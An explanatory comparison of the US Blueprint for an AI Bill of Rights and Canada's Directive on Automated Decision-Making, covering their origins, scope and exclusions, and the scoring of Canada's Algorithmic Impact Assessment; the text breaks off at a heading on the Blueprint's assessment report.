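# The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making: transparency and fairness in automated decisions

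## What are the two documents and where did they come from?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a non-binding white paper with five principles for automated systems that affect people in the United States, whether a government agency or a company runs them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, is an internal government rule that Canadian federal departments must follow when they use software to make or assist decisions about people. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that issues rules for departments; the Secretariat is the department that supports it.) Much of what the two documents cover is AI only in a weak sense, if at all. The *Directive* defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgment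 of a human decision-maker, so a short list of fixed rules can qualify.

### A home-care decision

One case in the Blueprint concerns an older client with disabilities who lost home health care paid for by Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The client's lawyer could not work out why, since the decision went against the state's past practice. At a court hearing, a witness mentioned that the state had recently adopted an algorithm to determine eligibility. The Blueprint does not name the state, which could be one of many. WBUR's *States use algorithms to determine who gets at-home care through Medicaid* (2025) reported that 3 million elderly and disabled Americans get health benefits at home, and that many states rely on algorithms designed by private contractors.

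The client did get to court, so some form of recourse (a way to challenge the decision) existed, but the lawyer went in without knowing what there was to challenge. Notice that an automated system had played a role, given in the letter that ended the care, could have fixed part of this. A meaningful explanation goes further and describes how and why the decision was reached, in terms the person can understand and use, such as which answer on an assessment form led to the client losing care. Notice alone can leave the fault hidden. In another of the Blueprint's cases, a benefits system changed its criteria invisibly and denied people benefits because of data entry errors, and the flaws came to light only after someone demanded an explanation and got one.

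Human review means that an official with the power to change the result looks at the case. It does little good if the official just accepts the machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias.

All of this happens during or after the damage, whereas people do an impact assessment before a system goes live, to work out whom it could hurt and how badly. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* describes how legal advocates and care providers worked with the research group Upturn and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub to audit a proposed home-care algorithm. They projected that it would cut off more than half of the people then receiving care. After the advocates took this to the state agency, the final version removed far fewer, though some long-time recipients still lost their care. An audit like that can change a system's results a great deal, but it can't settle who deserves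 care, which was the article's underlying complaint.

Fairness, the last of the basic ideas, has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a system does not treat some groups worse than others without good reason, or that one person got a fair process, regardless of what happened to everyone else.

### The American white paper

The Blueprint began as a magazine article, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* by Lander and Nelson (2021), which WIRED published on 8 October 2021. Eric Lander was President Biden's science adviser and directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy; Alondra Nelson was his deputy for science and society. They worried that machines trained on past decisions repeat past prejudice. They pointed to hiring tools that reject women programmers because existing staff are mostly men, mortgage algorithms that pick up on the link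 between zip codes and race, and a medical algorithm that understated kidney disease in African Americans and so kept patients from transplants. They attributed much of this to carelessness: unsuitable data, inadequate auditing, and too little diversity among the people involved. They wrote that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed one to guard against powerful technologies.

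Lander and Nelson proposed four possible rights for people: to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects their civil rights, to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have meaningful recourse if an algorithm harms them. The article also suggested that the federal government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy products that violate them, requiring its contractors to comply, or seeking new laws.

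A year of consultation followed. The office co-hosted six panel discussions with think tanks and advocacy groups, met with civil rights organisations and companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, took comments by email, and held two listening sessions that drew more than 300 people. It also issued a formal request for information, which brought 130 responses, including ones from the American Civil Liberties Union and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The request covered only biometrics, meaning technology that identifies people or infers things about them from their faces, voices or movements, so the formal written responses contain little about benefits decisions. Cases like the home-care one came up mainly in a panel on social welfare, where some panelists suggested that agencies should use automated systems only to give people benefits and never to take them away, a limit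 that none of the five principles includes.

The office released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. Its principles, in a sentence each:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before use, keep monitoring it, and be prepared to withdraw it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: those who design and run systems should prevent unjustified treatment or impacts that disfavour people by race, sex, disability or another trait that the law protects.
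- Data privacy: a system should collect only the data its context strictly requires, and people should have a say in what happens to data about them.
- Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: people should be able to opt out in favour of a human, where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly remedy a problem.

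Most of this was already in the 2021 article. The clearest addition is the option to opt out of the automated system and deal with a person instead. The office also added a technical companion, a long handbook that gives examples of harm under each principle and practical steps for avoiding it.

In their launch statement, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, all from the office, described how different people could use the Blueprint. Project managers could use it as a checklist, policymakers could write it into law, parents could take questions from it to school administrators, and workers could cite it when arguing for better conditions. They wrote that it was for, among others, "the older Americans denied critical health benefits because of an algorithm change."

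### The Canadian directive

Canada's document came out of the civil service, and the work started earlier. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, officials drafted a white paper on AI from October 2016 to October 2017, then the directive from October 2017 to March 2019. The Government of Canada (2018) published version 2.0 of the white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, in April 2018, with sections on search, chatbots and automated decision support.

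Most of the consultation on the Canadian directive took place in 2018. A January workshop drew more than 100 people from departments including immigration, border services and employment, and an "AI Day" in May drew 120 from industry, academia and government. A task force of 25 advised on legal issues, and officials met the Privacy Commissioner's office in September and outside experts in Toronto and Montreal. Most of the people consulted would have to run the systems or defend them in court. The list of consultations for those years includes no session for benefit claimants or visa applicants, whereas the White House office held open sessions for the public.

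Public opinion still mattered to the drafters. A 2018 paper proposing the directive's assessment tool, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, cited an Ipsos poll from that May in which only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI to implement policies such as who can immigrate, and 30% found it acceptable for deciding who gets support such as employment insurance. The paper argued that automation without trust would fail, however good the technology.

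The 2018 draft already had the directive's basic design. An early page on GCwiki, the government's own wiki, described four levels of impact, a questionnaire to find a system's level, and requirements that scale with that level. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Canada Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a blog post from November 2018, gave 26 November as the day the directive would take effect. But Jane Philpott, President of the Treasury Board, did not launch it until 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply.

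Its stated objective is partly protective and partly managerial. Departments should deploy automated systems in a way that reduces risks to clients, institutions and society, and that also leads to "more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions." The duties fall on one official, normally the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme that uses the system. In the April 2023 text they come in five groups:

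- Impact assessment: complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the scored questionnaire, and publish the results before the system goes into use.
- Transparency: give notice before decisions and a meaningful explanation after them, keep access to the software, and document what the system decides.
- Quality assurance: test for bias, monitor results, check the data, get outside experts to review the system, train staff, consult lawyers, and allow for human intervention.
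- Recourse: tell clients what options they have for challenging the decision.
- Reporting: publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives.

The Blueprint treats human review as something the affected person can ask for. Canada's Directive lists it under quality assurance, next to data checks and staff training, so it works as a control that the department applies to its own system. The Directive's recourse section is a single sentence about options that already exist.

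The directive has gone through several versions, while the Blueprint exists only in its October 2022 version. The 1 April 2021 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for a review every six months, but the government reviewed it less often. The third review, which involved more than 30 stakeholder groups, was under way in 2022 and led to amendments that took effect on 25 April 2023. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the review interval to two years and gave new systems until 25 October 2023, and existing ones until 25 April 2024, to meet the new requirements. Consultation on the fourth review ran until 8 January 2025, according to the Secretariat's wiki page for public servants, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The resulting amendments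 date from 24 June 2025. They kept the directive's five groups of duties, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated the same day, lists in plain words.

### Two legal traditions

The Blueprint's principles draw on American civil rights law, which forbids discrimination on particular grounds. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination lists those grounds, including race, sex, religion, age and disability, and ends with any other classification protected by law. The Blueprint adds that such discrimination "may violate legal protections", depending on the circumstances, so the principle covers more than the law forbids.

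The other American source is a set of privacy principles called the Fair Information Practice Principles. They derive from *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. They are general rules for managing information about individuals and have no single official wording. The Privacy Act of 1974 illustrates such rules in practice. A federal agency may keep only information about a person that is relevant and necessary to its purpose. The person can generally see and correct the record, and can go to court if the agency breaks the rules. A right to know how a computer used that record is a fairly small extension of the right to see it.

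The directive comes out of administrative law, which governs how officials use the powers that legislation gives them. The central idea here is procedural fairness, the duty to decide by a fair process. Under the directive's definition, the law requires more process when a decision matters more to the person. For example, someone facing removal from the country can expect more than someone waiting for a parking permit. The directive's four impact levels apply the same reasoning to software.

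In the home-care case, a civil rights lawyer would want to know whether the new algorithm cut care more often for Black clients, say, or for people with one kind of disability, which a single client's file can't show. An administrative lawyer would ask whether this client was told the reasons and had a chance to reply. A failure there is grounds for complaint even if the algorithm treated every group alike. The two legal traditions overlap, since the Blueprint has a notice principle and Canadian departments must test for bias, but they explain a good deal about what each document emphasizes.

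The two documents also have different purposes. The White House office exists to advise the president, and it described the Blueprint as a "national values statement and toolkit", with a disclaimer that it is non-binding. The Canadian government calls the directive a binding policy, though Mabkhout, writing in the law journal *Lex Electronica*, notes that directives in general guide officials' discretion without having true binding legal status. The White House office could recommend a human alternative in hospitals, schools and banks because nobody had to provide the staff for it by a set date. The Canadian drafters had to limit the directive to the government's own decisions and to requirements an assistant deputy minister could carry out. The better test for the Blueprint is whether anyone with power over automated systems adopted its principles, and for the directive, whether departments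 followed it. It would be unfair to fault the Blueprint for having no compliance deadline, or the directive for not covering landlords.

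## Which systems and organisations does each document cover?

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights bases its scope on what a system could do to a person, while the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its scope on the decisions that Canadian federal departments make.

### The Blueprint's two-part test

The Blueprint covers automated systems that have the potential to meaningfully affect the American public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy chose this two-part test over a definition of AI because such definitions shift as the technology changes, and because much simpler tools can cause the same harm.

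The Blueprint defines "automated system" broadly enough to include nearly any software. The definition covers any system or process that uses computation, even for part of the job, to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy implementation, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. It excludes "passive computing infrastructure", meaning intermediary technology that neither influences decisions nor collects data. The Blueprint's examples are web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching, data storage and cybersecurity. A company that rents servers to a tenant-screening firm is therefore outside the Blueprint, even though the screening software couldn't run without the servers. The exclusion depends on what the technology does, so a storage company would presumably lose it if it started scanning customers' files to flag suspicious tenants.

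The impact condition narrows the Blueprint's scope the most. It covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, including voting and freedom from unlawful surveillance. It also covers equal opportunities in areas such as education, housing, credit and employment, and access to critical services, from health care and government benefits to non-deceptive information about goods. Matchmaking software in a video game is an automated system, but it does not appear to affect any of these. The Blueprint's definitions set no threshold for a "meaningful" effect. The office asked instead that safeguards be proportionate to the harm or the risk of it.

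The Blueprint can apply even when no one is making a decision. Its examples of harm include a tracking device for lost items that stalkers used to follow people, and apps that generate fake nude images of real people. It also asks developers to consider harm to communities. In one example, an algorithm for deploying police repeatedly sent officers to neighbourhoods they already visited often, even when those neighbourhoods didn't have the most crime, which is a harm to the neighbourhood more than to any one resident.

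The Blueprint is intended for governments at all levels and companies of all sizes, so it covers both a school district and a three-person start-up.

### The American carve-outs

The Blueprint applies less fully to systems used by the police, the military or the intelligence agencies. According to its legal disclaimer, the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence work.

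The office said that police work requires a balance between telling people about a system and protecting sensitive information, so agencies may adjust or drop notice to protect their sources and methods. It said that national security and defence activities need "alternative, compatible safeguards" because they interest foreign adversaries and often involve classified data. The office expected these safeguards to come from existing policies, such as the Defense Department's AI ethics principles and a similar set for the intelligence agencies. The Blueprint can inform how agencies apply those policies "where feasible". The office also counts certain law enforcement and homeland security activities as national security, which probably brings in a good deal of border and immigration work.

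The argument about notice is reasonable for a live investigation but much weaker for the other principles. A police force can test a facial recognition system for higher error rates on darker skin before officers start using it, without revealing any sources. The carve-out is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the Blueprint, which lists criminal justice among the sensitive domains that need extra protection.

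The office answered that these agencies are still subject to judicial, privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to existing rules such as a December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in the federal government. If an agency couldn't publish a report on a system, the office wanted it to give the information to oversight bodies and civil liberties officers. Apart from that reporting step, most of these protections existed before October 2022.

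The Blueprint's disclaimer also states more broadly that applying the principles may not be appropriate, in whole or in part, given how an agency intends to use a system to achieve its mission. This provision is not limited to security, so a benefits agency could rely on it as easily as the FBI.

### The directive's five conditions

The directive's scope is narrower and much more exact than the Blueprint's. It covers only systems that meet all five conditions in the Government of Canada's scope guide.

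Canada's Directive applies only to federal departments as defined in the Financial Administration Act, officially about 97 institutions. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American risk framework for Canada, puts the number at about 400, but the official count is safer to use. The Directive does not cover provincial governments or private companies unless, as *SCITUS* notes, they contract with federal institutions.

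The department must also have developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, or significantly modified it since then. Significant modifications include giving the software new analytical capabilities or using it on a different group of clients. Security patches, a move to cloud hosting and retraining that leaves the model's capabilities much the same don't count. An old system can therefore stay outside the directive for years. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a firm that sells digital services to governments, describes how Service Canada has since 2013 used tax data to find people eligible for old-age benefits and write to them just after they turn 64. Going by the date alone, a system like that comes under the directive only once it is significantly modified.

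The third condition is that the system plays a part in an administrative decision, which an official makes under legal powers and which affects a person's rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit or benefit, admitting someone to Canada, authorising a drug for sale and launching an investigation into someone's conduct. The Directive also protects foreigners outside Canada, whereas the Blueprint's test refers to the American public.

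Canada's directive covers systems that help an officer make a decision as well as systems that make the decision themselves. Its 2023 text refers to "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client", and a system that gives the officer a score or summary is covered even if the officer has the final word. Otherwise, a department could avoid every requirement by describing its software as advisory.

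The system must also replace or assist human judgment. If a regulation limits a programme to people aged 18 or over, software that rejects younger applicants is out of scope because it only applies a clear legal rule. Software that calculates costs from published prices is also out of scope. But if officials devise their own points system for ranking applicants by hardship, the software that adds up the points could well be in scope, however simple the arithmetic, because the rules are based on the officials' judgment.

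The directive does not cover systems that only apply clear statutory criteria, and this is probably the condition that leaves the most harm uncovered. The Blueprint describes a system that denied people benefits partly because of data entry errors. A Canadian system exempt under this condition could make the same mistake with a client's date of birth, and only ordinary rules, such as those on privacy and security, would still apply.

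Lastly, the system must be in production, meaning its results affect real clients. A small pilot counts if its outputs feed into real decisions, but a test on sample data does not, because the government didn't want to burden researchers or discourage experiments.

The directive originally covered only services to the public. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, treated the exclusion of internal services as a key problem. Amendments in April 2023 extended the directive to hiring, performance management and security screening inside government. A public servant whose manager uses software to score her work is now a client, much like someone applying for a benefit. The review also addressed the word "recommend" in the older scope clause, which had caused confusion about what the directive covered. Wording about a related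 assessment has replaced it.

### Who is outside the directive in Canada

The largest omission is the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority. The government says the agency's founding statute puts it outside the directive, as a similar statute does for Invest in Canada, which promotes foreign investment. The tax agency did send people to the January 2018 workshop on the directive. Button describes it as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software and calls its exclusion a gap. That seems right, though it is mostly up to Parliament to close the gap, because the Treasury Board can't amend a statute. Under the 2023 text, agencies can adopt the requirements voluntarily by signing an agreement with the Secretariat.

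The 2023 text also excluded seven agents of Parliament, the independent offices that report to Parliament instead of to a minister. They are the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer, and the commissioners for lobbying, official languages, information, privacy and public sector integrity. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting this exclusion to protect more clients and reduce risks.

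There is good but indirect evidence that the Treasury Board accepted the proposal. The June 2024 edition of the Government of Canada's scope guide mentions the excluded agents of Parliament, but the edition of 24 June 2025, the date of the amendments, does not. However, the government's short summary of the amendments covers transparency, senior accountability, testing and consistency, but not scope. The other conditions in the guide are essentially the same in both editions. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line with the amended directive.

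The 2021 version of Canada's directive expressly excluded national security systems. The 2023 version has no such clause, but a separate policy, the Policy on Service and Digital, still excludes them. The exemption depends on the type of system, so ordinary hiring software is not exempt just because a security agency runs it. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, because the Forces are not a department under the Financial Administration Act.

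In the scope guide, the Secretariat calls its approach to national security systems "evolving" and asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to comply as far as they can without harming security. A department might meet every requirement except the publication of sensitive details. This request is more specific than anything in the Blueprint's carve-out, but it is not binding. The Canadian guide also has no general exemption for law enforcement, and it lists facial recognition that picks out people for extra scrutiny as in scope.

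Other critics in Canada have focused on the law behind the directive. Cofone (2026), in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, warned that if Parliament passes new privacy rules for business but leaves the Privacy Act, which governs how federal bodies handle personal information, unchanged, Ottawa will hold companies to stricter obligations on automated decisions than its own institutions. FIPA (2026), a privacy group based in British Columbia, asked for a legal duty to test government AI and automated decision systems for necessity and proportionality. Neither proposal targets the directive's exclusions, but the tax agency is subject to the Privacy Act, so a duty in that Act could cover it where the directive can't. Both submissions went to a review of the Act that the Secretariat opened in 2026 with 23 proposals for change.

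### Four cases

The table applies both scope tests to four systems. The Blueprint column assumes that the system operates in the United States.

| System | Blueprint | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm's hiring filter | Covered | Not covered |
| Visa application sorter | Doubtful | Covered if a Canadian department uses it and it does more than apply clear legal rules |
| US state benefits algorithm | Covered | Not covered |
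| Government chatbot that advises the public but decides nothing | Covered if bad advice could cost someone a benefit or service | Probably not covered |

Which document covers a hiring tool depends partly on who uses it. The Blueprint lists employment among the opportunities it protects, so it covers a retailer's résumé-screening tool, although other laws determine whether the retailer has to do anything. If a Canadian department used the same tool to choose candidates for interview, the directive would apply.

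The Blueprint covers government benefits at every level, including the state benefits algorithm in the home-care case. Canada's directive would not apply to a province that bought the same algorithm, so it does not cover many of the decisions that matter most to people on low incomes.

The directive reaches further than the Blueprint on immigration. Macdonald (2025), in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service*, listed the immigration department's triage of applications among current federal uses of AI. The directive covers sorting by complexity when a machine has worked out the criteria, but not sorting by age or province of residence under a legal rule. It is unclear whether the Blueprint covers the American equivalent. An applicant in Lagos isn't obviously part of "the American public", though a US citizen waiting for a spouse's visa is, and the government could describe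 the vetting as homeland security work.

Chatbots are the hardest systems to classify. Under the Canadian guide, the directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs clients to government websites. A public chatbot that tells someone she probably doesn't qualify for a benefit falls between these examples. If she believes it and never applies, no official makes a decision about her, so the directive's rules on notice, explanation and recourse have no decision to apply to. The Blueprint handles this case better because its test concerns access to benefits, and a system that interacts with people counts as an automated system.

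### Generative AI and AI agents

The Blueprint came out about eight weeks before ChatGPT, but its definition already covers generative tools. If a caseworker uses an AI assistant to draft a summary that helps decide a benefits claim, the assistant aids a decision and affects access to a critical service.

Whether Canada's directive covers a tool depends on how an official uses it. The directive applies when an officer has an assistant summarise a client's file to help determine eligibility. It doesn't apply when the officer uses the same assistant to summarise a news article for colleagues, brainstorm or draft a document, as long as that use doesn't affect anyone's rights or interests. If a department has given thousands of people a general-purpose assistant, the question therefore arises for each of them and can't be settled once when the department buys the software.

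AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, make this harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive's definition may extend to an agent that delegates tasks or makes transactions. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, departments should always check whether the directive applies. One of the guide's examples is an agent that reviews incoming applications, checks whether they are complete, and flags files or makes recommendations to officials. If the agent only checks for empty fields, it is out of scope, but if it also makes recommendations about a client's application, the directive covers it.

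The guide also warns that staff under pressure may begin to treat an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. A tool that a department introduced for clerical work could then come within the directive's scope without any change to the software, and after the department should have assessed it.

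## How is a system's impact assessed before it is used?

The White House office and the Treasury Board both expect someone to study an automated system before it affects people, and both call the result an algorithmic impact assessment. But a Canadian department fills in a questionnaire that produces a number, which determines the safeguards the department must provide, while the Blueprint's version is a written report for the public, with no such number.

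### The Canadian questionnaire

Officials complete the Canadian assessment online. The October 2025 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce that risk. An earlier edition listed 51 and 34. Each scored answer has a fixed weight. The tool is open source, and in the Government of Canada's *aia eia js* code repository, the label of every answer ends in the number of points it is worth. For example, a "yes" might be worth 3 points and a "no" nothing.

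The risk points fall into six areas:

| Area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, groups served | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether officials can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, money and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
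| Data | Personal information, security, accuracy, bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment gives up to 75 points for mitigation. Up to 10 are for consultation, and up to 65 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as keeping a record of every recommendation the system makes.

Departments publish their completed assessments, where the points for each question are easiest to see. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two of the department's tools. They sort work permit applications from people already in Canada and approve the eligibility of routine ones, using rules that staff wrote. Officers handle the rest, including every refusal, and make the final decision on all applications.

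Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning model for employment insurance. When new information arrives about an old claim, someone has to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these recalculations come in every year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that staff can close claims where the benefit wouldn't change.

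Both departments used the previous version of the questionnaire. These are some of their answers, with the points each one added:

| Question | Work permit tools | Employment insurance model |
|---|---|---|
| "Are stakes of the decisions very high?" | Yes, 4 | No, 0 |
| Is there intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes, 3 | No, 0 |
| Does the system make assessments that need judgement or discretion? | Yes, 4 | No, 0 |
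| Does it use personal information? | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 |
| "Will the system interface with other IT systems?" | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 |
| Impact on rights or freedoms | Little to none, 1 | Little to none, 1 |
| Impact on economic interests | Little to none, 1 | Little to none, 1 |
| All risk points | 52 | 30 |
| All mitigation points | 35 | 29 |
| Impact level | II | I |

The employment insurance model got 18 of its 30 points from questions about data and only 9 from questions about impact. For the work permit tools, a connection to other IT systems counted as much as very high stakes. These weights make sense for an official worried about privacy breaches and fragile software, but less sense for deciding whether a human should have the final word on someone's application.

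The immigration department's answers also seem inconsistent. It said that the stakes were very high but rated every impact on people as little to none. It reasoned that the tools don't cause negative impacts themselves because they can only approve eligibility and never refuse anyone. That is a fair point about refusals, but an applicant whose case the tools fail to identify as routine could still wait longer than someone in the same position whose case they do identify.

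The new version addresses this gap. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) adds a rating for the harm to people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, and a question on whether a client could lose out by not being subject to the system. Officials must also state whether they have checked for proxies, meaning ordinary facts such as a postal code that stand in for a protected trait such as race. They now rate what the impacts "could" be, rather than what they would "likely" be. The new version also drops the question about very high stakes.

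### From points to safeguards

If a department has at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. Below 80%, mitigation has no effect on the result. On the October 2025 totals, a department needs 60 mitigation points to get the deduction. The tool then converts the risk score to a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III, and 76% or more is Level IV.

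The level then determines what the department must do. This is the scheme in the directive's April 2023 text:

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal | Same as Level II | Two experts, or journal publication |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
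| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | Humans can intervene at specific points and make the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published for common results | Individual explanation with any denial or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
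| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses, and proof that staff completed them |
| Continuity plan if the system fails | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the civil servant who runs the department) | Treasury Board |

Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus) is the government's method for examining how a system's effects vary with people's sex, age, race, disability and other factors. The June 2025 amendments renumbered parts of the directive, but the Secretariat's guidance still describes four impact levels, with stricter peer review and human involvement at higher levels. Duties at every level include testing for bias, consulting lawyers and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

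Suppose a department builds a system that recommends which applicants should get a hardship grant, and the system scores 90 of the 169 risk points. That is 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 75 mitigation points, or 83%, the tool takes 15% off the 90, leaving 76.5. That lowers the score to 45%, which is Level II.

The department can now let the system decide without a human. It no longer needs the deputy head's approval, training courses, a continuity plan or the published documentation. It still needs peer review, GBA Plus, basic notice and individual explanations for refusals.

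The discount changes a system's level only if its score is just above a boundary. Under the October 2025 totals, a system with roughly 87 to 99 risk points can drop from Level III to Level II, and one with 129 to 149 points can drop from Level IV to Level III. The drop from Level II to Level I, for systems with about 44 to 49 points, may matter as much, because Level I requires no notice, peer review or GBA Plus.

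The argument for the discount is that it gives departments a reason to do more than the minimum, but some of the points reward things the directive already requires. In the employment insurance assessment, the department earned 2 points for having a process to test its data for bias, 2 for having a recourse process, and 2 because staff could override the model. In that version of the questionnaire, a department could therefore count the possibility of human override towards a discount that removed the duty to have a human make the final decision. Consultation is optional in practice, because a department that consulted nobody would lose 10 points but could still reach 65 of 75, well above the threshold for the discount.

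### How severe can a Level II system be?

A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and zero on everything else would get 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which is Level II. No real system would score like that, because software that decides things about people almost always uses personal information and usually draws on several sources and connects to other systems, all of which add points.

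The work permit tools give a rough idea of a realistic total. They scored 32 points outside the impact area. Adding the maximum 52 points for impact gives 84, which is 49.7% of 169 and still Level II. This calculation mixes points from the old version with totals from the new one, which has more questions about data, so the real figure would probably be higher and might well reach Level III. It would still be close to the threshold, even for a system whose owners had said that its effects on people's rights, health and finances were very high and irreversible.

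That is hard to reconcile with the directive's description of the levels. In the 2023 text, the Secretariat described Level II decisions as likely to have reversible, short-term impacts, and Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual impacts. An official could choose the Level IV description for every impact question and still end up with a Level II or Level III system.

Level IV is very hard to reach. Full marks on impact and data, the two largest areas, come to 107 points, or 63%. Full marks on the project area as well bring the total to 129 points, or 76%, which only just qualifies. So very few conceivable systems would need Treasury Board approval, and a department with good mitigation could avoid it even for those.

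The tool adds up scores for different kinds of risk, so low scores for data can offset very high scores for harm. The scoring rules don't set a minimum level for systems with very high harm scores. Adding one would fix most of the problem. For example, any system that officials rate as having a very high impact on rights could be assigned at least Level III, regardless of its total score.

Adding points lets everyone see where a system's score came from. In 2018, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* presented the scores as a way for teams to see exactly where they accrued risk and where they could reduce it. This works reasonably well as a design aid, even if the total is crude. The crudeness is a problem, though, because the same total also determines the minimum legal protections for the people affected.

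### When departments complete and publish it

Officials complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, to learn which requirements to plan for, and again before launch, to check that their answers match the system they built. Many questions therefore have two forms. For example, officials say at the design stage whether they will consult the clients the system will affect most, and before launch they say whether they did.

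The Secretariat recommends that a team with several kinds of expertise complete the impact assessment. It also tells departments to involve their privacy office, their GBA Plus specialists and their lawyers, who join at the concept stage, before anyone builds or buys the system.

If officials don't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. Much is unknown at the design stage, so this lowers the first result, whereas a cautious rule would raise it. The second round should correct most of the errors, but by then the department has planned its budget and staffing around the lower level and has good reason to hope the result doesn't change.

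The department publishes the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data. It must then review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems, systems that affect many clients, and cases where conditions change quickly. In its scope guide, the Government of Canada says that a significant modification calls for a new assessment, which will show whether new requirements apply.

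The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) also proposed requiring the responsible official to approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and to send it to the Secretariat before launch. The current guidance refers to a reporting clause with the same number, 6.5.2, which suggests that a similar requirement was adopted but doesn't show its exact wording.

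### Peer review

Peer review is the main outside check on a department's answers to the questionnaire. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (January 2025), the reviewer first compares the answers with the evidence and confirms the impact level. If the answers look wrong, the review stops until the department has corrected them. The reviewer then examines the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and whether the department is ready to comply with the rest of the directive.

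Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. They can come from government, universities, advocacy groups, unions or private firms. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. One expert is enough at Levels II and III, though the Secretariat strongly recommends several, since few people know both machine learning and ethics well. Level IV requires at least two independent reports. The department publishes the review before launch, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property concerns prevent full publication. The Secretariat also encourages the department to publish its response.

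The department also chooses the reviewer and often pays them. The guide says reviewers must disclose payment as a possible conflict of interest, and it advises against using reviewers from the same department or having two departments review each other's work. These precautions are sensible, but a department can still pick someone it expects to be sympathetic.

A more serious weakness is that Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that scores its system too low avoids the check that would have caught the mistake. For example, the department responsible for the employment insurance model said that it was 90% accurate in identifying claims with no change, and that in the worst case it would mark a claim as unchanged when the claimant was owed more money. The department still rated the economic impact as little to none, and the model came out at Level I.

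Staff make random manual checks on these claims, and an officer will recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file. But Level I doesn't require notice, so a client who was underpaid may not know to ask. A reviewer might have concluded that the errors were rare and small enough to accept, but nobody outside the department was required to check.

### The Blueprint's assessment report

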